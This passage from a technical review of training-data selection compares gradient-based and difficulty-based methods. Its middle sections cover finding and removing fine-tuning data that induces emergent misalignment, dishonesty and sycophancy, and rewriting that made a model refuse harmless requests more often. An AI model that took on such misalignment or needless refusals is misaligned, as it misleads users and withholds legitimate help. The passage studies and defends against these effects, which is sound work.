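GradAlign did best in every row, but its lead over random selection ranged from 23.6 points on Countdown to 0.2 on SuperGPQA. The large gains came from pools that the researchers had built to contain many useless problems. The Countdown test is also easier than it looks, because a simple text search could probably have found the puzzles by their distinctive format. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so the smallest gains on web problems may be noise.

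The target set can be very small. Countdown accuracy was 32.7% with ten validation problems and 34.0% with a hundred. In the mathematics experiment, training directly on the validation problems raised accuracy on those problems more than GradAlign did, but the improvement didn't carry over to the test sets.

### Noise from few responses

A problem's gradient depends on which responses the model happens to write. Yang and colleagues scored the same problems twice with fresh responses and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

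Most of their experiments used only 16. If the noise averages out in the usual way, the correlation at 16 would be a little under 0.2. Selection can still work, because the chosen problems only have to be better on average. At that level, the true alignment of the top quarter would average about half a standard deviation above the mean, compared with 1.3 for a perfect ranking.

Cosine similarity makes some of this noise worse. If only one of 16 responses is right, the average for right responses comes from a single text, but cosine similarity gives the problem as much weight as one with eight right responses. A developer could reduce the noise by sampling more responses for problems near the cut-off.

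### Faulty rewards

In the corrupted-reward experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the scores for half the problems with coin flips. The flips don't depend on the responses, so the resulting gradient averages to zero, and any single estimate of it is noise that rarely aligns with the target direction. In the first round, only 17.8% of the problems GradAlign chose had corrupted rewards. Choosing problems with success rates closest to half gave 81.8%, because coin flips make the model appear to solve a problem half the time.

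Some faulty problems are easier to filter out by difficulty. *LongZero* (2026), which trains models on questions they generate themselves, reports that the questions a model always failed were often defective, for example because two source documents gave conflicting values. Dropping problems the model never answers correctly removes these, but it can't catch problems where an unreliable checker sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same answer.

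Consistent errors by the checker are a greater danger for GradAlign because the same judge model scores both the validation problems and the candidates, so any bias affects both sides of the comparison. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a lenient checker accepted final answers outside the required box during training, and the models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter checker fixed this without lowering accuracy.

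### Stale scores

Scores become outdated as the model learns. A problem it couldn't solve may start to produce a gradient, and a problem it has mastered stops producing one. In the Countdown experiment, the share of Countdown puzzles in GradAlign's selection fell from 92.9% at the start to 62.1% after 50 steps. In the other experiment, the share of corrupted problems rose from 17.8% to 29.9% over 100 steps, so the ranking also became less reliable.

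GradAlign therefore collects new responses every ten steps. Yang and colleagues point out that old responses may contain no examples of what the model has since learned to do. Reusing them would take less compute, and importance sampling can reweight them by how likely the current model is to write them, but they note that the weights become very uneven as the model changes. They didn't test other refresh intervals, so ten steps is an untuned starting point.

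### LESSER in reinforcement learning

LESSER's output-layer gradients can replace the full gradients in GradAlign, with the rest of the method unchanged. Zhang and colleagues repeated the coin-flip test with 512 candidate problems, selecting 128 with each method. Rewards were corrupted for 38 of the problems selected with LESSER, 35 of those selected with full gradients, and 111 of those selected because their success rates were closest to 50%. The 27% share of corrupted problems with full gradients is higher than Yang and colleagues found.

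Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixed pool with the same share of Countdown puzzles, using two random seeds. LESSER and full gradients reached the same final accuracy after 50 steps, and LESSER matched the final accuracy of random selection in 15 steps. In the first round, LESSER and full gradients chose 69% of the same problems, far more than in SFT. One likely reason is that each problem's gradient combines 16 responses, which averages out some of the differences between the two kinds of gradient.

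Scoring one round took 18.1 minutes with LESSER and 63.3 with full gradients. Both figures leave out the time spent generating the responses, so the proportional saving over a whole round is smaller. The stored features for one problem shrank from 6.2 GB to 33 kB.

### Choosing by difficulty alone

In the formula for g_problem, the factor √(p(1 − p)) depends only on how often the model succeeds, and the difference between the average gradients gives the direction. Cosine similarity ignores that factor. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) uses only the factor and has no target set.

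The factor is also the standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores. It is largest, at 0.5, when the model solves a problem half the time, and falls to 0.14 when the model succeeds 2% of the time. At that rate, 16 responses to a problem will all be wrong 72% of the time, and the work of generating those 16 is then wasted.

To avoid that waste, Goldilocks predicts the standard deviation of a problem's scores before the main model answers it. A separate 0.6-billion-parameter model, the selector, reads eight random problems and usually picks the one with the highest prediction. One time in five it picks at random, so that it keeps learning about problems it might have underrated. After the main model answers the chosen problem 16 times, the selector learns from the actual standard deviation of the scores. It can therefore make predictions for problems that the main model has never tried.

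Mahrooghi and colleagues trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on a pool of more than 3 million mathematics problems. Goldilocks finished 2.7 to 4.3 points above standard GRPO and reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps. They tuned GRPO's learning rate and batch size first, and gave both methods the same hardware budget, including the processor that ran the selector. On a pool of about 50,000 problems, Goldilocks gained 0.3 to 4.5 points over GRPO, but for one of the five models, a method that tracks past results on each problem did better than Goldilocks.

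Goldilocks can't favour Countdown over algebra, or one kind of mathematics over another, so it suits a pool that already matches the task. It may also be less affected by coin-flip rewards than a rule based on measured success rates, since the selector can't distinguish randomly corrupted problems by their text. But real checkers often make errors on a recognisable type of problem, such as ambiguous questions, and the selector could learn to select those.

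### Tests from late 2026

Later studies found smaller benefits from both approaches. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested GradAlign with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Over five runs, average accuracy was 48.3% with standard GRPO, 48.8% with GradAlign and 50.1% with LearnAlign. When they reversed the order of the rewards for 20% of the problems, accuracy fell to 47.3%, 47.8% and 48.6%, respectively.

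Jia and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which scored 54.8% and 54.1%. It discards individual responses whose gradients oppose the average for the same problem. Their baseline is also odd, because discarding a random 5% of the responses gave 52.1% with correct rewards, better than either alignment method. Still, a small gain on GSM8K is plausible, since its problems are all alike and few are off target. *CircuitLens* (2026), which selects problems using a different signal, similarly found gains of up to 2.9% over random selection on a varied pool and no detectable effect on a narrow one.

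*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of selecting or reweighting responses, with 12 runs of each on a 7-billion-parameter model. Standard GRPO raised average accuracy by 7.8 points, and none of the eight methods clearly improved on it. One was a difficulty filter that kept a problem only if two or three of its five responses were right. But it discarded the other problems after the model had answered them and didn't replace them, so it trained on less data without reducing the number of responses the model had to generate.

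Singh and colleagues tested a filter that, like Goldilocks, selects problems before the model answers them. It predicts the model's success rate on each of 24 problems, and the model trains on the six with predicted rates closest to one half plus two others chosen at random. With the same number of generated tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, but gave no significant gain on the remaining four. Doubling standard GRPO's initial learning rate brought its accuracy within half a point of the filter's.

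Their results also cast doubt on the usual explanation for such filters. At the standard learning rate, the filter increased the share of problems with both right and wrong responses in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them. The filter tended to help when the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidates, a rule that held in five of six preplanned tests. The large gains from Goldilocks roughly fit this rule, since four of its five models still failed more than half of the test problems from the 3-million-problem pool after standard training.

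None of these three studies directly compared gradient alignment with a difficulty filter. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' experiments on web problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they first removed every problem that the model solved less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. Their description implies that they also applied this filter before random selection. If so, GradAlign's gains of 0.2 to 4.2 points on those four tests were in addition to any gains from the difficulty filter.

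## Removing examples that push a model towards bad behaviour

A preference score can also identify training examples to remove. The developer collects pairs in which one response shows the unwanted behaviour, makes that response the target, and ranks the training examples by how much they push the model towards it. The developer then removes the highest-ranked examples and trains the original model again on the rest.

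Removal uses the same calculation as selection, with the two responses swapped. If the preference direction is (0, 2), an example with gradient (3, −1) has a preference score of −2 and a removal score of 2. Influence functions suit removal better than selection because their derivation assumes the model has already trained on the examples being scored.

Training on fewer examples usually changes a model less, so even random removal can reduce bad behaviour. A developer should therefore compare the retrained model with one retrained after random removal, as well as with the original model.

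### Emergent misalignment

Most removal experiments study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model behave badly on other subjects too. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, in models fine-tuned on code with security flaws. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice and in several model families.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. In one example, a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer is advised to skip courses and watch home-renovation shows for six months. They asked the model 44 questions on other subjects, such as how to put out burning oil or what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rated fewer than 5% of its answers as misaligned before fine-tuning and about 45% afterwards.

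Fine-tuning on good advice doesn't have this effect. One explanation is that the model learned to represent a harmful character in its earlier training, and bad advice of any kind strengthens this character. If so, the harmful examples may share no words or topics with the bad answers they cause, so a search for similar text would miss them.

### PRISM's removal experiment

Lin and colleagues used PRISM to look for examples that make a model dishonest. They worked with three models and three kinds of harmful data, each of which also had a correct version: insecure code, mathematics with mistakes and wrong medical answers. They first fine-tuned each model on harmful data alone and on correct data alone. The table gives the percentage of dishonest answers on a part of MASK that supplies the relevant facts.

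| Model | Data | Original model | Harmful data only | Correct data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Code | 53.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 53.3 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical | 53.3 | 74.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Code | 52.9 | 52.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Mathematics | 52.9 | 65.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Medical | 52.9 | 52.2 | 35.0 |
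| Qwen-3-14B | Code | 59.9 | 61.7 | 50.7 |
| Qwen-3-14B | Mathematics | 59.9 | 70.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen-3-14B | Medical | 59.9 | 56.6 | 36.5 |

The researchers continued with the five combinations of model and dataset in which harmful data made the model more dishonest than the original model. This rule excluded the medical data for both Qwen models, although they were 17 and 20 points more dishonest after training on wrong medical answers than after training on correct ones. It included the code data for Qwen-3-14B, which became less than two points more dishonest than the original model.

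For each combination, they mixed harmful and correct examples so that 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% were harmful, which gave 20 settings. In each setting, they ranked the training examples using pairs of responses from before and after fine-tuning, removed the same share of examples with every method, and retrained the model.

They also compared PRISM with two methods that don't use the pairs. One uses a judge model to classify each example as harmful or not. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Earlier research had found a feature linked to a misaligned character, and this method ranks examples by how strongly they activate that feature. The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

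| Examples removed | Ranking quality (AUROC) | Dishonest answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2% |
| Random | 0.50 | 56.9% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.43 | 56.8% |
| Judge model | 0.63 | 57.0% |
| PRISM | 0.66 | 53.1% |

The judge and the autoencoder feature did no better than random removal. PRISM's average was about four points lower. It gave a lower rate than no removal in all 20 settings and a lower rate than random removal in 19, tying in the other.

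### How much the results support PRISM

Each rate comes from one training run and has a standard error of about three points, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about four. PRISM beat random removal by more than twice that in only one of the 20 settings (47.4% against 56.9%). The evidence for PRISM is that it gains consistently across settings, but these share the same questions and only three models, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tests.

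In nine of the 20 settings, including all five with 1% harmful data, the model trained on the full mixture was no more dishonest than the original, so there was no added dishonesty for removal to fix. For Llama with 1% incorrect mathematics, training on the mixture had already lowered the dishonesty rate to 48.5%, and removing examples lowered it further to 44.5%, whether they were chosen by PRISM or at random. Training on correct mathematics alone gave 47.4%, so removing the harmful 1% can't explain all of that further drop.

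When a large share of the data was incorrect, removing examples only partly undid the damage. With half the mathematics data incorrect, Qwen-3-14B gave dishonest answers 68.6% of the time before removal and 65.3% after it, compared with 59.9% for the original model. PRISM did best when half the medical answers were wrong, lowering Llama's rate of dishonest answers from 65.0% to 55.8%.

The test questions may also overlap with those in PRISM's target pairs, since both come from MASK. Lin and colleagues describe separate target and test questions for their general benchmarks but not for MASK. Some of PRISM's gain may therefore be specific to the questions in the pairs, an advantage the judge and the autoencoder feature did not have.

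The judge's performance also varied widely by subject, which its average does not show. In the half-harmful medical mixture, its ranking was almost perfect, at 0.98. For mathematics, its scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. The judge had to decide whether an example was harmful, and a model may not classify a wrong sum as harmful even if it detects the mistake. Prompting the judge to assess correctness might have worked much better.

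### Directions in a model's activations

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) instead represents a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, as a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces while the model reads text. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations for responses that show the trait and subtract the average for responses that don't. The result is much like a preference direction, but in activation space rather than parameter space.

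If a(x, y) is the average activation for prompt x and response y, then v · a(x, y) measures how strongly the response shows the trait. Concept Influence uses this quantity as the target of an influence function:

score(z) = ∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The score estimates how much training on z strengthens the trait in the model's answers, with the sign chosen so that a high score means more of the trait. Computing it takes as long as computing an ordinary influence function, because it still requires a gradient for every example.

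Two simplifications avoid the gradients. Projection difference compares the stored response y with the response y′ that the model would give to the same prompt:

projection difference = v · ( a(x, y) − a(x, y′) )

The vector filter uses only v · a(x, y) and ignores the model's own response. Suppose two stored responses both have a projection of 0.9 on the evil direction. If the model's own responses have projections of 0.1 and 0.85, the projection differences are 0.8 and 0.05. The vector filter ranks the two examples equally, even though the second would teach the model little that it doesn't already do.

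Kowal and colleagues derive both methods as approximations to Concept Influence. The derivation substitutes the identity matrix for the Hessian and for a second matrix, which describes how a training step on one text changes the activations for another. The second substitution amounts to assuming that what the model learns from one text carries over fully to every other, which is least plausible when the training data and the test questions are on very different subjects. The last step, from the gradient to a difference between two activations, is an informal argument, not a proof.

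They tested the methods with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. A judge model scored the retrained models' answers for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. The two simplified methods also beat influence functions when the training data was close to the test questions, as it was for opinions and medical advice. On mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

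Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference, and almost 20 minutes with either kind of influence function, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian.

The vector filter also did well on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations. Training a Qwen2 base model on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. However, the level of harm was low to start with, so there was little to remove.

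### Why the two papers disagree

Lin and colleagues tested these methods, along with LESS and IF-Guide, in their 20 settings. The averages are very different from what Kowal and colleagues' results would suggest.

| Method | Ranking quality (AUROC) | Dishonest answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 0.48 | 56.9% |
| Projection difference | 0.48 | 56.9% |
| Vector filter | 0.52 | 55.5% |
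| IF-Guide | 0.53 | 55.2% |
| LESS | 0.31 | 57.2% |
| PRISM | 0.66 | 53.1% |

The disagreement comes partly from the data. Twelve of the 20 settings use mathematics with mistakes, and Kowal and colleagues also found the simplified methods unreliable on this kind of data.

The traits differ as well. A reader can usually recognise an evil or sycophantic answer from its text, but the same answer on MASK can be honest or dishonest depending on the facts in the prompt. A single direction may represent this kind of dishonesty less well. The measures also differ, since one is an average score from 0 to 100 and the other is a share of answers.

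The most important difference may be how each experiment built its target. Kowal and colleagues used directions designed to capture each trait, but their ordinary influence functions used the gradients of a few evil responses with nothing subtracted. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, every method had to build its target from the same pairs of responses from before and after fine-tuning. In each paper, the best-performing method had a target that clearly contrasted good and bad responses. Neither paper compares a well-built activation direction with a well-built set of preference pairs.

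Oddly, LESS has an AUROC below 0.5 in all 20 settings, meaning it tended to rank harmful examples as less influential than correct ones. Reversing its ranking would give an average AUROC of 0.69, higher than PRISM's. The cause could be a sign error, or the scores could reflect some other difference between correct and incorrect examples, such as gradient size. A developer with a few labelled examples should check that a method ranks harmful examples above correct ones before using it to remove data.

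A third test supports the explanation about targets. Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. It used each method to remove half of the mixture, retrained the model on the rest and measured how often its answers were misaligned.

| Method | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers |
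|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97% | 0% |

The probe is a direction in the activations, like the one in the vector filter. Rosser and Lee trained it on responses that another model wrote to show the behaviour either strongly or not at all. With the probe as the target, a simple projection did far better than an influence function. The judge did better still, because bad financial advice is easy to recognise by reading. A developer should try a judge first when the harmful examples look harmful, and use influence scores when they don't.

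The table also shows that removing more of the harmful examples doesn't always help more. The method based on the shift in activations removed slightly fewer of them than the influence function did, yet it left only half as many misaligned answers, evidently because some harmful examples do more damage than others.

### Which harmful examples matter most

Paulo and colleagues tested that directly in September 2026, using data that consisted entirely of bad advice. Their target resembles the gradient of a problem in GRPO, with a judge model scoring ten of the fine-tuned model's answers to each test question.

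They compared this ranking with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. For each condition they trained 12 models, combining four random initialisations with three orders of the data. The table shows the results for career advice after removing 20% of the examples.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
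| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

These results are more reliable than results from single runs. Each model gave 440 answers, so random variation in the answers alone would move an average over 12 models by only about 0.7 points. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference, so the effect doesn't come from shorter training.

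The ranking was also informative in the middle. The researchers split the data into ten groups by influence and trained on each group separately. The top group gave a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth of the data did, and the bottom group gave one about 20 points lower. The rate declined across the whole range between them, though not perfectly steadily.

This is good evidence that high-scoring examples, as a group, cause more misalignment than low-scoring ones, but the low-scoring ones are not harmless. Training on the lowest-scoring 5% still produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the highest-scoring 5%. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered the rate by only five percentage points because the remaining examples were enough to teach most of the same behaviour.

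The most influential advice tended to be confidently absurd, such as telling a would-be programmer to get a certificate in typewriting. The least influential was often merely unhelpful, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. These differences don't fully explain the scores. A judge model rated the examples for wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities, but its ratings matched the influence scores only moderately, and selecting data by those ratings had less effect than selecting it by influence.

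In a separate test, half the examples were good advice. WildGuard distinguished good from bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. But removing the examples with the highest influence scores led to slightly less misalignment than filtering with WildGuard. AUROC against harmful and harmless labels, the measure Lin and colleagues report, therefore doesn't fully predict the results of retraining.

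Removing examples according to another model's scores usually had some effect, but less than using the model's own scores. On the data about cars, the correlations between different models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

### Behaviour without a narrow source

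In every experiment so far except the OpenAssistant test, the researchers had planted the harmful data. Rosser and Lee also tried to remove ordinary habits that OLMo 3 7B picks up during fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question and assuring users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples with influence functions, probes, activation methods and a judge, and removed the top 10% or 25%.

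For most habits, none of the methods did better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples that ranked highest for this habit didn't make the model use such phrases less. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which the model did less often after the researchers removed the examples that probes or the judge had identified.

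Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. As evidence, they found that training on coding problems alone also produced the habits, though some more weakly. Refusal was again the exception and didn't increase. If they are right, no small set of fine-tuning examples causes such a habit, and an influence score can only rank examples that contribute about equally.

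### Rewriting examples in place of removing them

An influence score estimates the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight, with its response unchanged. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same scores are more useful for deciding which responses to replace. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

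Researchers scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples with influence functions and selected the 1,600 with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its prompts and replaced the responses with either refusals or statements of willingness to comply. They retrained the models after each change and did the same with random groups.

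Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and didn't reliably beat doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model abstained on after the researchers replaced 1,600 responses with refusals.

| Model | No change | Random examples | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
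|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The one-step estimate helps to explain the difference. Deleting an example removes its gradient, g_old, from the training step. Replacing its response also adds a new gradient, g_new, so the step changes by g_new − g_old, which has the same form as a preference direction. Suppose the direction that favours abstention is (0, 2), and the stored response, which tries to answer an unanswerable question, has gradient (3, −0.5). Its effect is −1, so deleting it gains 1. A refusal with gradient (3, 2) has an effect of 4, so replacing the stored response with it gains 5.

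The experiment therefore shows that a high or low score can mark a prompt where a different response would matter, even when the original response has little effect of its own. It doesn't show that the original response caused the behaviour, and the failure of deletion suggests that it didn't. That failure may not extend to every influence score, however. Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5% of a large and varied dataset, while Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a narrow one. Luo and colleagues also targeted the likelihood of a reference refusal, with no worse response to subtract, so we can't infer from their result how deletion would work with scores based on preference pairs.

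Rewriting has a drawback, because the replacement refusals were generic and not tailored to the question. With OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%. In a similar experiment on refusing harmful requests, rewriting the highest-scoring examples raised the model's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, but lowered its score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals, from 0.52 to 0.25. Rewriting random examples left the XSTest score almost unchanged at 0.50, so targeting the highest-scoring examples strengthened the refusals but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

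## Judging whether the selection helped

A model trained on selected data can improve for reasons unrelated to the preference pairs. The pool may be so redundant that any small sample works about as well, or the judge may favour the style of the selected responses. ProDS and PRISM both have results on standard benchmarks, but they differ from the methods they are compared with in more than the selection target, so those results don't isolate the effect of the target.

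### ProDS against other targeted methods

Guo and colleagues selected 5% of the 270,000-example pool from LESS, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on it, and compared the results with those from LESS and three simpler methods. BM25 ranks training examples by the words they share with the target prompts, DSIR compares the frequencies of short word sequences, and RDS compares the model's internal representations. Guo and colleagues left random selection out of this comparison, so the random scores in the table come from Xia and colleagues.

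| Training data | MMLU | TyDi QA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25 5% | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| DSIR 5% | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| RDS 5% | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| ProDS 5% | 50.8 | 56.6 | 43.1 |

ProDS scores higher than any other 5% selection on all three tests, but it beats training on the whole pool only on TyDi QA. The paper reports a 1.2-point gain for ProDS over LESS on BBH, measured against the 41.9 that LESS scored when Llama-3.2-1B chose the data. When Llama-2-7B chooses the data for both methods, the gain is 1.6 points.

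The LESS and whole-pool scores match Xia and colleagues' published figures exactly, so Guo and colleagues probably copied them. If so, any small difference in software, training or scoring between the two laboratories would make ProDS look better or worse in the comparison. The ProDS scores also have no measure of variation between runs.

### ProDS against all of Alpaca

For open-ended prompts, Guo and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to select 10% of Alpaca, then compared a model trained on that selection with one trained on all 52,002 examples. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10 on five test sets with 1,030 prompts in total. On WizardLM, the winning score was 1.14, about two and a half standard errors above parity, which is 1. The average winning score across the five sets stayed above 1 at every selection size they tried.

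The main method compared with ProDS here was IFD, which doesn't take the target into account. IFD came out slightly ahead at 5%, and ProDS was ahead at 10%, 15% and 20%. Guo and colleagues suggest that IFD is good at finding the very best examples but not at finding which of the middling ones suit the target. IFD's lead at 5% may be noise, since each average has a standard error of about 0.03 if ties were as common as on WizardLM. But even equal scores at 5% would count against ProDS, because a targeted method should have its largest advantage when it can keep only a few examples.

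Beating the full dataset is also limited evidence that the selection helped, because a random subset might do as well. In *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), models trained on half the data did about as well as models trained on all of it, and random sampling often beat five ways of scoring examples by difficulty. Random selection did less well on Alpaca, where a random 10% scored only 0.75 with the 1-billion-parameter model. Guo and colleagues don't report a result for a random 10% with Llama-2-7B.

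### PRISM on four models

Lin and colleagues selected 5% of the same pool for each of four models and averaged three runs of every method. They used the target and test questions from LESS and added MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, setting aside a fifth of them as the target set. The table gives PRISM's score minus LESS's, in percentage points. Exact match on TyDi QA, unlike F1, requires the whole answer to be identical to the reference answer.

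| Model | MMLU | BBH | TyDi QA, F1 | TyDi QA, exact match | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −1.6 | −3.6 | +1.5 | +4.8 | +0.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.1 | −0.3 | +4.5 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +1.5 | +4.0 | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.2 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +2.1 | +0.1 |

PRISM clearly improved results on TyDi QA, but with Llama-2-7B it scored lower than LESS on MMLU and BBH and no better than random selection on either. A gain of 0.1 on MATH-500 amounts to one more problem solved across three runs of 400 problems each. Lin and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied, so it is hard to say which of the other small differences are real.

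Exact match rose more than F1 for three of the four models, so part of the TyDi QA gain may come from how the models phrase their answers. If the correct answer is "December 2001" and a model writes "in December 2001", its F1 is 0.8 and its exact match is 0. Dropping "in" raises exact match to 1 but adds only 0.2 to F1. A developer may well want tidier answers, but tidier answers don't mean that the model finds the right fact more often.

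One row of the published results appears to contain a copying error. Four of the five Llama-2-13B scores for projection difference, the activation-based method from Kowal and colleagues, match its Llama-2-7B scores to the second decimal: 39.69 on BBH, 47.26 and 31.30 on TyDi QA, and 4.83 on MATH-500. Every other method scored between 49 and 50.1 on BBH with the larger model. This doesn't affect the comparison with LESS, but PRISM's lead over projection difference on Llama-2-13B is unknown for every test except MMLU.

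The comparison also lacks the models' scores before fine-tuning and after training on the whole pool. This matters most for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The model solved 13.9% of the MATH-500 problems after training on PRISM's selection and 12.5% after training on a random one. Both kinds of training may have made it worse at mathematics, with PRISM's selection doing less harm.

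A smaller experiment includes both of those baselines. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to provide safety guardrails for AI agents, using a private pool of about 2,000 safety examples, and tested it on the ATBench benchmark. PRISM's selection beat the full pool at every share they tried, from 20% to 80%, and the best result came from 40%, or about 800 examples. Because the data is private, nobody outside the laboratory can repeat the experiment. It also covers only one model and doesn't include LESS. The best share probably looks slightly better than it is, because the researchers identified it from the test scores. Since every share beat the full pool, some of the examples may have made the model worse, and a much simpler filter might have removed them too.

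### An outside test of gradient selection

Nayak and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested gradient selection without promoting a gradient method of their own. Their target sets contain only reference answers, so their results apply to LESS and the parts of it that ProDS reuses, but not to preference pairs.

Earlier papers had often changed the measure of similarity between candidates and targets at the same time as the rule that turns similarities into a selection. Nayak and colleagues varied them separately. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from Tulu V2, a pool of about 198,000, for five tasks with between 8 and 81 target examples each. They trained Llama-2-7B three times for each setting, drawing a new sample each time for the random baseline.

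In their test with ten groups of candidates, similarity measured with LESS gradients predicted the target loss on every task and the task score on four of the five. They then split the closest group into ten smaller ones and trained on 500 examples from each. The loss still rose with distance, but the task scores hardly differed. Many different subsets of the closest tenth of the pool therefore seem to work about equally well. If ProDS mostly reorders examples that LESS already ranks in its top tenth, that would help explain why the two methods' scores are so close. Guo and colleagues don't report how much the two selections overlap.

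When every measure used the same selection rule, LESS gradients gave the best task scores on BBH, TyDi QA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Selecting data by the model's internal representations worked best on grade-school mathematics. Targeted selection usually beat random subsets when the budget was small. As the budget grew, random subsets often matched or beat the methods that don't use gradients, and on programming they were competitive with all of them.

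Nayak and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the ideal selection can beat a random one. The main part of the limit that depends on the number of examples, B, shrinks in proportion to

B^(−1/d)

where d is the number of dimensions used to represent each example. With the 8,192 dimensions of the LESS gradients, going from 500 to 10,000 examples shrinks this term by less than 0.04%. It would shrink by 26% if the data varied in only ten dimensions, and Nayak and colleagues note that the effective number may be much lower than 8,192. The proof also assumes a loss with a single minimum, which language models don't have. A simpler explanation is that the pool contains a limited number of highly relevant examples. Once a method has taken them, a larger budget adds weaker ones, while a larger random sample picks up more of the relevant ones.

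The selection rule also mattered. The original LESS rule did worse than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. Round-robin selection did well with few examples, while rules that spread the selection more evenly over each target's nearest candidates did better with many. A new method can therefore beat LESS just by using a better rule. ProDS adds up similarities over all its pairs instead of taking the best match, so its gain could come from this change as well as from the preferences.

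Results also changed with the model and the pool. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B Base scored higher before fine-tuning than after it. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the pool contained nothing useful for the model to learn, or that some test material had leaked into its earlier training. They also repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent dataset. In these experiments, the similarity measures that need less compute often matched or beat LESS gradients on reasoning, programming and mathematics. LESS still led on TyDi QA with every model, and no selection rule was consistently best.

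### One method in three laboratories

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, also reran LESS with Llama-2-7B and a 5% budget. Together with the earlier experiments, this gives three measurements of how far LESS beats random selection, in percentage points.

| Experiment | MMLU | TyDi QA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | +3.7 | +3.5 | +2.6 |
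| Lin and colleagues | +1.3 | +5.8 | +3.6 |
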